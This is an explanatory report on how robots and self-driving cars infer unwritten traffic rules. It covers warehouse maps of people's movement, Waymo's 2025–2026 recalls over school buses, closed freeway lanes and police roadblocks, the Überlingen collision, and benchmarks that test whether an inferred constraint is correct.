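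The twin draws each aircraft's climb and descent performance from a distribution based on past flights, so its aircraft vary as real ones do. This variation matters because controllers leave margins for what they can't predict. If every simulated Boeing 737 descended identically, these margins would look unnecessary, and an observer could mistake them for an additional rule.

Its predictions are still far from exact. For descending Boeing 737-800s, its most likely prediction of the descent rate was off by an average of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard industry model. If an error of 566 feet per minute lasted two minutes, the aircraft would be more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height. An observer would have to allow for such errors before concluding that a controller's margin was larger than necessary.

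To check the twin, Pepper and colleagues also used logs of trainee controllers working through 31 exercises at a training college. The logs cover 32 runs of each exercise, with different instructions each time, whereas real traffic never repeats so exactly. If a nominal model gave some instruction a 10% chance of appearing in a run and it appeared in none of the 32, adding a constraint against it would raise the likelihood of those runs by a factor of about 29. But the trainees had all taken the same course, so what they avoided might reflect their instructors' advice more than the practice of working controllers. The exercises also take place in an invented sector, so the logs can't be used to learn the local habits of controllers in a real one.

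## Warehouses: robots among people and other robots

A warehouse operator has more control over traffic than an air traffic controller. The operator writes the rules, trains the staff and can change the building, so it can often remove the need to infer a constraint. For example, if workers and robots keep meeting head-on in an aisle, the operator can make the aisle one-way and paint arrows on the floor.

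Warehouses can also keep people and robots apart. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (Farrell, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes fenced work cells, which reduce accidents but cost money and take up floor space. When a package falls in a robot's way, operators often shut the robots down while a worker clears it.

Other operators set the robots' routes in advance. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) describes six robots that carry mufflers to the assembly line at Volvo's truck operations, making up to 130 trips a day. Ceiling cameras track the robots and obstacles, and central software sends each robot along a network of routes that engineers laid out, so the robots don't have to work out which way traffic flows.

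### Where inference is still needed

Robots still need to infer other agents' constraints in aisles they share with walking staff or forklift drivers, and where they meet robots from another maker. *Safe Worker-collaborative Navigation for Robotic Intralogistics in Infrastructure-free Warehouses*, a project page from the French national research agency (ANR), notes that existing systems for shared spaces require people to move carefully. Robots that don't predict people's movements usually stop whenever something is in the way, which is safe but slow. Robotic forklifts benefit most from early predictions because they are heavy and can't swerve quickly.

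There is very little published work on inferring constraints in working warehouses. Most of the relevant evidence comes from laboratories, campuses, a shopping centre and simulations such as *IndustryNav* (2025), which has 24 virtual warehouses with moving forklifts, robots and workers.

A robot also needs to estimate whether a worker has seen it. If a worker steps in front of a robot he hasn't noticed, the robot can't infer from this whether he would normally give way. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (Haug, Stippel and colleagues, 2026) estimates awareness from the direction of a worker's head. The score is 1 when the robot is directly in front of the worker's face and falls to 0 at the edge of the worker's field of view.

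In a simulated 25-second encounter, the score was 0.34 when the robot was near the edge of the worker's view, 0.88 when it was near the centre and 0 when the worker looked away. The method handles one person at a time and does not account for eye movements. A worker may also face a robot while thinking about something else, so a robot that keeps going because the score is high could hit him.

### Maps of dynamics

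A robot can learn local habits of movement by building a map of dynamics, which adds statistics about how people move at each point to an ordinary floor map. One type, the CLiFF-map, stores the usual combinations of speed and direction at each location, so a corridor with two-way traffic can have two typical directions instead of a meaningless average. It doesn't need complete trajectories, which helps when shelves block the robot's view. Another type, the STeF-map, divides movement into eight directions and records how their probabilities change over the day.

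*NeMo-map* (2025) points out that a map of dynamics does not itself predict where a particular person will go. Zhu, Rudenko and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Human Motion Prediction Using Spatio-Temporal Maps of Dynamics*, add that step. Their software watches someone for three seconds and then predicts the path one second at a time. At each step, it draws a typical speed *v*ₛ from the map and adjusts the person's current speed towards it:

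$$v_{t}=v_{t-1}+(v_s-v_{t-1})\,e^{-\beta(v_s-v_{t-1})^2}$$

The software adjusts direction in the same way. β controls how quickly the map loses influence as the person's movement departs from the usual pattern, and the researchers set it to 1. If someone is walking at 1 m/s and the map suggests 1.4 m/s, the predicted speed is 1.34 m/s. If someone is heading 30 degrees away from the usual direction, the software predicts that they will turn about 23 degrees towards it. The formula barely changes the predicted direction of someone walking directly against the flow. The software therefore treats the flow as a habit that people may ignore, not as a constraint.

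Zhu and colleagues tested this on recordings from a Japanese shopping centre and a university building in Edinburgh. They measured the average distance between the predicted and actual positions over the whole path:

| Prediction method | Shopping centre, up to 60 seconds ahead | University building, up to 20 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| CLiFF-map for the time of day | 5.3 m | 3.0 m |
| One CLiFF-map for all hours | 5.6 m | 3.1 m |
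| Trajectron++, a neural network | 11.8 m | 3.8 m |
| TUTR, a newer neural network | 12.1 m | 3.4 m |
| Constant speed and direction | 16.2 m | 7.9 m |

One day of recordings was enough to build the maps for the shopping centre. The neural networks were slightly better there for predictions only 10 seconds ahead. They had no floor plan, and some of their longer predictions went through walls. The maps showed where people had walked, so much of the maps' advantage may come from knowing the layout.

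In the university building, people often slowed down or stopped at the end of their path, but the maps tended to predict that they would keep walking. TUTR's error at the final position was 4.4 metres, compared with 5.8 for the best map. The maps' weakness could matter more in a warehouse, where workers stop at shelves all day.

### Unwritten traffic rules in a food warehouse

In *The ILIAD Safety Stack*, Molina, Mannucci and colleagues mapped how people moved through a working warehouse owned by the food producer Orkla in Örebro, Sweden. For four days, an operator drove a forklift as usual while its sensors recorded the people around it, producing about 725,000 detections and 5,000 trajectories. The map showed that people walked clockwise around one shelving unit and kept to the right in a narrow corridor. The researchers call these patterns "unwritten site-specific 'traffic rules'".

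Keeping right is plausibly a convention. Walking clockwise might be one too, or workers might collect goods in an order that takes them that way. It's impossible to tell which from the map, because it has no nominal model of where people would walk without a rule. Observing which way several workers walk when the anticlockwise route is clearly shorter would give better evidence.

The researchers then had a robotic forklift drive a route of about 100 metres among the staff, five times with each of three sets of features:

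| Features in use | Completed runs | Median speed | Safety slowdowns or stops per minute (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stops only | 4 of 5 | 0.25 m/s | 0.21 |
| Also reacts to nearby people and plans routes with the map | 3 of 5 | 0.22 m/s | 0.27 |
| Also projects an arrow on the floor to show where it is steering | 5 of 5 | 0.25 m/s | 0.18 |

With safety stops alone, someone had to press the emergency brake during one run. With the second set of features, the forklift got stuck once, and the team abandoned another run because it was interrupting work. These differences are too small to show which set is best. The team never tested the map on its own, so these runs can't show what it contributed.

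In a simulation of the same warehouse, adding the map did not clearly change the robot's efficiency. Molina and colleagues attribute this to the narrow aisles and the forklift's wide turns, which left it few alternative routes. A robot that can't choose a different path gains little from inferring which way people walk, even if the inference is correct.

### A recording with a known rule

Nobody could score the Orkla map against a correct answer because the rules were unwritten, but researchers can set the rules in a laboratory. *THÖR-MAGNI* (Schreiter, Rodrigues de Almeida and colleagues, 2024) contains 3.5 hours of recorded movement by 40 participants in a university laboratory, also in Örebro. Participants drew cards telling them which of seven places to walk to next. In some recordings, others carried buckets and boxes or moved a large poster stand, much as they might in a warehouse.

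Two conditions are especially useful for testing constraint inference because the room had floor markings and a one-way passage with stop signs in one and neither in the other. Schreiter and colleagues made a map of dynamics for each. A researcher could use the recordings without markings as a nominal model and check whether a method finds the one-way rule in the recordings with markings.

However, the researchers always recorded the condition with markings first, so that participants would react naturally to the markings. If participants kept using the passage in one direction after the markings were removed, the nominal model would already include that habit, and the method might miss the constraint. *THÖR-MAGNI Act* (2024), which adds labels for what participants were doing, notes that accurately labelled recordings from industrial settings are rare. Most datasets show people walking and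 standing in public places.

### Does better prediction help?

In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (January 2026), Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues tested whether robots that predict people's movements more accurately also move among them better. They analysed data from 80 participants, half at the University of Michigan and half at a laboratory in Toulouse. Two participants at a time built towers of blocks at tables around a square 3.5 metres wide, while a robot moved between the same tables at up to 0.3 m/s.

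Each pair worked with five versions of the robot. One ignored people altogether, one assumed they would stand still and one assumed they would keep their current speed and direction. The fourth used a neural network called HST, and the fifth used CoHAN, a planner that expects people and robots to cooperate in avoiding each other. The researchers compared predictions up to 4.8 seconds ahead with what people did:

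| Prediction | Average error in Michigan | Average error in Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| People stand still | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| People keep their speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| HST | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

The participants and the team as a whole were slightly less productive when predictions were more accurate. People moved more smoothly, but they didn't report less discomfort or a lighter workload. The robot that ignored people reached its own goals fastest, and the team did more with it than with HST or CoHAN, though participants found it less comfortable than HST.

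Two predictions can have the same average error but different consequences. If a robot underestimates a person's speed, it may cross in front of them and block their way. An equally large overestimate might only make the robot wait. For navigation, correctly predicting who will reach the crossing point first matters more than how many centimetres the prediction is off.

Participants also cooperated less than the robot did. Stratton and colleagues measured how much each side changed its movement to avoid a collision, with negative values for moving closer to one. The robot averaged 0.03 and people −0.04 in Michigan, while in Toulouse the robot averaged 0.18 and people 0.02. CoHAN's predictions were worst in Michigan, as one would expect if it wrongly assumed that people would do their share to avoid collisions. The researchers suspect that people there found the robot easier to ignore because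 it weighed 24.5 kg, compared with 227 kg in Toulouse, but the sites also differed in other ways.

A robot that learned from recordings of people passing one another could therefore infer that people make room for each other and wrongly expect them to make room for it too. The experiment took place in a laboratory, with a slow robot and people who were unfamiliar with it. Warehouse staff who encounter the same robots every day may behave differently, and they would have more reason to stay out of the way of a forklift.

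### How habits differ between places

An operator with warehouses in several countries might want to reuse what its robots learned in one of them. *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a dataset released in July, contains recordings of robots and pedestrians at seven university campuses and a science museum across Germany, Japan, Singapore, Spain and the United States. Overhead cameras at seven of the eight sites provided 43.5 hours of pedestrian movement.

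The researchers looked at pairs of moving pedestrians who came within 4 metres of each other. People in Germany and the United States mostly passed on the right. In Japan and Singapore they tended to pass on the left, though less clearly in narrow corridors. The side people choose tends to match the side they drive on. In crowded places, people followed one another in lanes, so more of their close encounters were with someone in front of or behind them.

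Walking speed differed more between sites than between open areas and corridors at the same site. People left less space beside them in corridors than in open areas. Marpally and colleagues caution against attributing such differences in distance to culture, because the corridors also varied in width. The museum's visitors walked slowly partly because they were looking at exhibits, so their speed is weak evidence of how people walk to work in Tokyo.

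Prediction models trained on older, smaller datasets did worse on the new recordings. The average error of the newest model, MoFlow, rose from 0.21 to 0.31 metres, and to 0.54 metres for people who were moving, even though the test counted only the best of 20 predictions. A robot's predictions are therefore likely to be worse at a new site until it has local data.

The national driving side is a reasonable first guess for which side of an aisle people will use. It would have been correct for the narrow corridor at Orkla, since Swedes drive on the right. But a robot could not have inferred from it that people walked clockwise around one shelving unit, because that depends on the building.

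### Fleets and their interfaces

Robots under one controller don't need to infer each other's constraints, because the controller knows each robot's task and route. The controller may still need to predict delays, since robots can hold one another up in ways that are hard to calculate. *DeepFleet* (2025), from Amazon Robotics, presents prediction models trained on data from hundreds of thousands of robots in Amazon's warehouses. One of its four designs focuses on the area around each robot, and another represents the whole fleet as an image.

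The data include the robots' goals, and Amazon doesn't need to infer traffic rules its own engineers wrote. DeepFleet therefore leaves open the harder problem of predicting what people, or machines outside the fleet, will do. A map of dynamics could help predict what people will do. *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments* (2026) uses CLiFF-maps to predict where crowds will form and plans a robot's route accordingly.

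Robots from different makers need a common way to exchange information. VDA 5050, a German industry standard, defines messages between such robots and a central controller. OpenRMF, an open-source platform that Farrell and colleagues used, connects to each fleet through software called a fleet adapter, so it can assign tasks and coordinate routes across fleets. Shared information replaces inference only for what it covers. If an interface transmits a robot's next destination but not the gap that robot keeps from others, another robot still has to infer the gap or allow for the worst case.

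In Farrell and colleagues' tests, several types of robot moved among people in a warehouse-like area. OpenRMF assigned the tasks, but each robot avoided collisions on its own and treated the others as beyond its control. It used their positions, headings and speeds, not their plans. The two roped quadrupeds described earlier could infer more from each other's movements, but only because each knew how the other planned. Competing makers may not want to reveal how their robots plan.

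An interface can't supply the plans of a person on foot, or of a forklift driver whose vehicle isn't connected. Farrell and colleagues trained their pedestrian collision avoidance on 30 minutes of recordings of two people walking at different speeds. Those recordings can't show the habits of a particular warehouse's staff.

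## Failures when a convention is misread or missed

Researchers can inspect every calculation behind a simulated car's mistake, but when a real car misjudges other road users, outsiders mostly depend on what its operator discloses. In the United States, a company that recalls a vehicle or its software must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. These reports usually give dates, the number of incidents and a short description of the defect, but often not the part of the software that failed.

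In a self-driving car, perception software recognises what is around the car, prediction software estimates what others will do next, and planning software chooses the car's movements. If the car drives past a police officer who is holding up a hand, it may have failed to recognise the officer, predicted that the officer would wave it through, or registered the signal but given priority to something else. A video would look the same in each case. Better methods for inferring constraints could correct the wrong prediction, but not a failure to recognise the officer or a bad choice of priorities.

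### A roadblock made of moving cars

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol used a traffic break, or rolling roadblock, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris. As Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, patrol cars with their lights on zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody behind can pass. This leaves an empty stretch of road ahead where crews can work.

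One of Waymo's driverless cars tried to pass anyway. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes it edging towards an opening and hesitating until a patrol car swerved into the gap. Barmann's *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (2026) describes a bolder attempt to speed past two patrol cars in the fast lane and then steer around the one that swerved. The car eventually waited in line with everyone else. The Highway Patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident.

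Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks when he moved to California. The first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind because he took the police car swerving ahead of him with its lights on as a signal not to pass. In effect, he inferred a constraint from behaviour that would make no sense without one. A patrol car that was simply travelling somewhere would drive straight, so a nominal model without a roadblock would give zigzagging a very low probability.

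The other drivers' behaviour was also evidence, because people with room to pass a slow car on an open freeway would rarely all stay behind it. A car that matched the traffic around it, as Landolfi and Dragan proposed, might have stayed back without recognising the roadblock.

The public accounts don't establish why the Waymo tried to pass. Barmann wonders whether its software recognises police cars only when their lights are flashing, which would be a failure of perception. The software may instead have recognised them and predicted they would move over, or it may have treated them as slow traffic to overtake. The Highway Patrol described only how its officers blocked the car.

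### Closed freeway lanes

A lane closure is an explicit constraint, marked by cones and signs, but it is temporary. A car that relies too much on its map, or on how traffic usually flows there, will misjudge it.

Parks notes in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Waymo reported the incidents that followed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp closure signs and entered construction zones that the authorities had planned in advance. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to Barmann, a passenger's video from that month showed a Waymo car speeding through cones and past police.

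Waymo stopped driverless freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall in June. It said that in the Bay Area incidents the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards (a planning failure), failed to recognise the construction zone (a perception failure), or both. Waymo left the form's separate space for the cause of the defect blank.

If planning was at fault, the software may have treated staying out of the closed lane as a preference, which a serious enough hazard could outweigh. If the software had treated it as a constraint, the car would have had to brake or avoid the hazard some other way. That isn't always safer, because an empty closed lane may be the only escape from a crash. Waymo doesn't disclose in its filing how its planner weighs these risks.

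The June update addressed both explanations. It improved how the cars recognise construction zones and gave these zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, which offers some protection. Waymo added better information about planned closures and more help from remote staff. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Barmann dates the return in California and Arizona to late July and early August.

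The incidents continued after the update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That is 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from the first incident in April to those on 18 May. Without knowing how far Waymo's cars drove on freeways in each period, we can't tell whether the update made such incidents rarer per mile.

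In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter quotes Waymo as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". But cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake. The seven that entered closed lanes on 18 May may all have met the same unusual layout, so they provide less evidence about how common the problem is than seven unrelated drivers would. They also show that one error can spread through a fleet within a day, whereas a human driver's misunderstanding usually affects only that driver's car.

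### California's freeway ban

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department called them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. It cited three Waymos that drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the attempt to pass the roadblock a day later.

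The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems. Potter reports that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, but kept operating on surface streets and testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over the closed lanes. Rivers reports that it covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. There had been no collisions or injuries. Waymo's remedy was to keep the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix. This works whichever part of the software failed, but it also prevents Waymo from seeing in normal service whether the cars have improved.

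### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over how its cars behave at junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers summarises the problem as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating its software on 6 November, about two weeks before filing the recall.

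The cause is easier to infer here than in the freeway incidents. The car followed the officer at first, so it presumably recognised both the officer and the signal. It may have treated the instruction as over once it lost sight of the officer. Waymo didn't confirm this in its public statement and promised only a better response to manual commands.

Remembering the instruction for longer would help, but it creates a different problem. Suppose an officer switches between "stop" and "go" every 30 seconds on average, at unpredictable moments. If the car saw a stop signal and then lost sight of the officer, the probability that the signal is "stop" *t* seconds later is

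$$P(\text{stop})=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+e^{-2t/30}\right)$$

The probability that the signal is still "stop" is about 86% after 5 seconds and about 51% after a minute. It never falls below 50%, because the officer may have switched to "go" and back again. A car that discards the signal too soon may drive into cross traffic, while one that waits until it is nearly certain the signal has changed will block the junction indefinitely. The car therefore can't rely on memory alone to decide when to go, and needs to see the officer again or look for other evidence, such as cross traffic stopping and the cars in the next lane starting to move.

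Hogan also asks whose instructions count. Someone who isn't a police officer might wave a car through a red light, or an officer might direct a robotaxi onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. The software could interpret either gesture correctly and still fail to determine whether to obey. It would have to learn the scope of the norm, including who has the authority to give the order.

### Wrong predictions about buses and trucks

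The causes of three older collisions are clearer because the companies explained what their software had predicted. In February 2016, a self-driving car from the Google project that later became Waymo was trying to get around sandbags in Mountain View, California. It moved out at less than 2 mph and hit the side of a public bus. Google said its software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield. The test driver had also expected the bus to yield. Google then changed the software to make it less likely to predict that buses and other large vehicles would yield.

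The software had in effect inferred a false constraint, or at least assumed that a real habit applied more widely than it does. Drivers often let a car move back into the middle of the lane, but a bus is harder to stop, and its driver may expect others to wait. The test driver also expected the bus to yield, which makes the prediction look reasonable but doesn't make pulling out safe. A short wait would have let the bus pass whether or not its driver meant to yield.

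In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. As the bus pulled out, its rear section hid the front section from the car. According to Cruise, the software predicted the rear section's movement from its prediction for the hidden front section. The bus stopped, and the car braked too late. Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles.

This was a mistake about how a vehicle moves, not about what its driver would consider polite. A similar mistake led to Waymo's recall over towed vehicles, which Parks lists among the company's earlier recalls. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. A Waymo hit the pickup, and another Waymo hit it a few minutes later. Waymo said its software had mispredicted the pickup's path because the pickup wasn't facing the direction in which it was being towed. In February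 2024, the company recalled the software on 444 vehicles.

A driver following the pickup could have seen that it wasn't moving as its orientation suggested, even without knowing why. Software can make the same check by comparing its last few predictions with what happened. If the predictions keep being wrong, the car can leave more room until the software finds a better explanation. This check would have come too late for the Google car, because the bus driver had no reason to show whether he would yield until the car began to move out.

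### A courtesy that overrode the law

In 2025, a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars out of other vehicles' way led them to break a written rule. US drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, and stay stopped until it turns off its flashing red lights and pulls in its stop arm. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or began to stop, then drove on too early.

NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo that passed a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September. The car had approached from a side street on the right of the bus and crossed in front of it, according to NHTSA's letter to the company. Waymo later explained the cause of a series of such violations unusually clearly, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

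1. A car stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus.
2. The car's software wrongly concluded that it was in the way of the school bus or of another vehicle with priority, such as a public bus.
3. A feature designed to avoid holding up such vehicles told the car to move.
4. The car drove on while the school bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. The problem began with an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions triggered the older feature at the wrong moment. A change that makes predictions more accurate on average could do the same, so testing prediction separately might not reveal the danger.

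The car wrongly concluded that it was holding up the bus, and its response was a separate, unsafe error. Even if the conclusion had been right, the car should have stayed where it was, because the law did not permit it to pass. Waymo's fix gave the duty to stay stopped priority over the goal of keeping out of the way, which should keep the car in place even if the predictions fail again.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. It updated the cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, Claims Journal reported that NHTSA was examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. The filing's explanation may therefore have been correct but incomplete, with another fault causing similar behaviour.

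Violations of written rules are much easier to count than breaches of unwritten ones. Police can cite a car for passing a stopped school bus, but a Waymo that doesn't allow a Pittsburgh left breaks no law, and unless there is a crash, the incident may annoy the other driver without being recorded. The public record therefore probably understates how often self-driving cars misjudge local customs. Most of the failures in Waymo's recent recalls involved signs, cones, police officers or school buses, all of which the law covers.

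### Two crews with different priority rules

People can also collide because they follow different rules. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both jets had human crews and TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots of each one to climb or descend.

TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The air traffic controller, who didn't know this, told the Russian crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

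Either priority rule would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had shared it. If both had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If both had given the controller priority, the Russian jet would have descended while the cargo jet, which he had not told to change height, stayed level. Such a rule is a convention because following it is safe only if the other side follows it too. Under international rules, pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise.

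Watching earlier flights would hardly have helped either crew predict what the other would do. TCAS and controllers seldom give conflicting instructions, so recordings of ordinary flights can't show which one a crew would put first. Once a conflict occurs, there may be less than a minute left to react. Road users face a similar problem when an officer's signal contradicts a working traffic light. If a self-driving car follows the officer but a driver on the cross street is looking only at the light, both may enter the intersection.

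### What crash rates can answer

Waymo defends its cars mainly by citing their overall safety record. In June 2026, TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reported the company's claim that its cars had driven more than 170 million miles and had a thirteenth as many crashes causing serious injury or death as human drivers, or about 92% fewer. By November, according to Potter, Waymo was citing 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing injury.

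These figures help show whether people are safer around Waymo's cars on average, including when the software misunderstands someone. A reduction of this size suggests that such misunderstandings rarely end in serious injury, perhaps because the cars brake well or keep enough distance. Avoiding serious injury matters more to a pedestrian than whether the software has inferred the right custom.

However, a crash rate leaves out failures that end without a crash. None of the 24 closed-lane incidents that Waymo counted in 2026 involved a collision, so they don't add to the crash count. The distance the cars drove through construction zones still counts as safe driving. The attempt to pass the roadblock isn't counted as a crash either, although officers had to swerve in front of the car to stop it.

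The 24 incidents without a collision also don't show that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if they were independent, they would be consistent with a collision rate of up to about 12%. Several happened on the same day and may have involved the same closure, so even higher rates can't be ruled out. A collision in a construction zone could also be unusually serious, because workers there may be on foot and rely on the lane being empty.

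An average over all driving can also hide a problem on one type of road. Waymo's passengers have used freeways only since late 2025, and only in five of its 15 markets, with long interruptions, so most of the driving in the company's figures was probably on other streets. The cars could have an excellent record there and still handle freeway closures worse than people do.

Comparing Waymo with human drivers would require knowing how often people enter closed lanes or pass rolling roadblocks when they have the opportunity. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the filing doesn't give the rate. For roadblocks, Hogan is confident that any other driver would have stayed behind the police. He thinks the Waymo would probably have avoided hitting anyone if it had got through, but that regulators can't accept even a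 small chance of a robotaxi driving into a road that crews believe is empty.

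## Testing whether an inferred constraint is correct

After an incident, outsiders can rarely tell whether a car inferred the wrong constraint, failed to detect something or set its priorities badly. Developers can test the inference separately, before any vehicle acts on it. But they need correct answers to compare the results with, and nobody has a list of the constraints that real drivers obey.

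### Planting a constraint and trying to recover it

In a recovery test, researchers choose a constraint, train simulated agents to obey it, and check whether the inference method finds it from the agents' trajectories. In 2022, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced the first common set of these tests for ICRL. Until then, researchers had mostly built their own tests, often on small grids.

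The benchmark's two highway tasks use 3,041 scenes from HighD, a dataset of German motorway recordings. One task limits the car's speed to 40 m/s (144 km/h), and the other requires a distance of at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The demonstrations come from a simulated driver trained to obey these limits, because the limits the recorded drivers followed are unknown. The researchers also checked that a simulated driver who didn't know the limits would often break them to earn more reward, since otherwise the limits would have had little effect on the demonstrations.

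They then trained a new driver with each method's inferred constraint and tested it in 100 runs:

| Inference method | Runs that broke the speed limit | Runs that broke the distance limit | Reward in the speed task | Reward in the distance task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties added to the reward | 14% | 19% | −19.3 | −17.0 |
| Variational (infers a distribution) | 24% | 31% | −0.9 | 4.6 |
| Maximum entropy (as in ICRL) | 31% | 41% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
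| Classifier | 33% | 33% | −0.3 | 3.8 |

Reward counts only until the driver breaks the limit. The penalty method had the lowest violation rate, but it drove so badly that this is weak evidence that it found the limits. The variational method balanced reward and violations better, but still broke the speed limit in about a quarter of runs. Subramanian and colleagues' later confidence-aware method did better on both tasks.

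The benchmark also includes demonstrations that break the planted constraint, as real drivers sometimes do. In tests on a simulated running robot, 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. As that share rose, the newly trained robots broke the constraint more often. The maximum-entropy method performed best, but it also did much worse at 80%.

These scores measure how an agent behaves under the inferred constraint, not whether the constraint is correct. If a method inferred a speed limit of 30 m/s when the true limit was 40, a driver who obeyed the inferred limit would have a violation rate of zero. Comparing the inferred constraint with the true one would reveal the mistake. Shah and colleagues made this kind of comparison by counting wrongly classified cells in a grid.

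Zhang and colleagues compared inferred limits with the true one for robots that were not allowed to go back beyond position −3. Their method was given the type of limit and one expert trajectory per robot. It placed the limit at −2.98 for one robot but at −2.05 for another, which would forbid almost a third of the permitted distance. The competing method was too strict for the first robot, at −1.23, and too lenient for the second, at −3.99.

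For every method, the maze tests measured overlap by marking as forbidden the 15% of each map that the method rated most likely to be off limits. This makes methods with different scoring scales comparable. But it tests only whether a method can locate the obstacles, not whether it can determine how much of the map to forbid.

Rules written as formulas are harder to compare because different formulas can allow the same behaviour. *ILCL* (2025) planted rules in temporal logic, including one that required an agent to always avoid red areas and to avoid blue ones until it reached green. One recovered formula was structured differently, but an agent trained with it broke the planted rule in only 1.3% of runs. A test should therefore compare the trajectories the formulas allow, not how they are written.

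### Why high reward and good imitation can mislead

In another *ILCL* task, a simulated gripper had to insert a peg into a shallow hole while keeping the peg in contact with certain surfaces. With the recovered rule, the gripper earned 95% of the expert's reward but broke the planted rule in 11.2% of runs.

Missing a constraint can increase reward. In Zhang and colleagues' zigzag maze, a planner with a perfect map scored −68.3. With a map from an adapted imitation method, its score rose to −45.6, but it spent 23% of its time inside real obstacles, compared with 6% with the perfect map. In a different maze, another imitator spent only 0.1% of its time inside obstacles but reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starting points.

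Even perfect imitation would not prove that the constraint is right. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall across the road and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 40 metres to stop, so a careful driver is never within 40 metres of the wall at that speed. The recordings would fit a rule against hitting the wall and a rule against being within 40 metres of it at 20 m/s equally well.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that safe demonstrations can't distinguish a rule against failing from a rule against entering any situation from which failure is inevitable. The set of those situations is called a backward reachable tube. An expert who avoids failure must also avoid the whole tube, so both rules lead to the same behaviour. Under idealised conditions, constraint inference returns the tube.

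The difference matters when another vehicle uses the constraint. A lorry that brakes at half the rate needs 80 metres to stop, and a car that adopted the lorry's constraint would slow down much too early. Qadri and colleagues trained two simulated vehicles, one more agile than the other, to avoid the same round obstacle. From about 200 demonstrations by each vehicle, their method inferred a larger forbidden region for the less agile one. The researchers suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different abilities and keeping only the region forbidden to all of them, which should match the obstacle more closely.

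### Testing on new drivers and new sites

The true constraint is unknown in recordings of real people, but a correctly inferred constraint should still help predict behaviour that wasn't used to infer it. Developers can fit the constraint to some of the trajectories and compare its predictions with the rest.

If researchers randomly split short clips of recorded traffic between the training and test sets, the same commuter may appear in both, and a model that has learned that commuter's habits will look as if it has learned a general rule. Holding out all the clips from some drivers for testing is a stronger test, and holding out an entire site is stronger still.

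*ILCL* changed the surroundings in its tests. The gripper learned from holes tilted by up to 10 degrees and was then tested on tilts of 45 and 90 degrees. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), a robot that had learned to avoid four cups used the same constraint with new starting points and goals. This tests the constraint on new routes but not in new surroundings.

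When an inferred constraint fails to predict behavior at a new site, the constraint may be wrong, or people there may not follow it. A model of the Pittsburgh left should fail at 40th Street and Penn Avenue, where left-turners have their own arrow. If the model works at most other junctions in the city, only the constraint's scope needs correcting.

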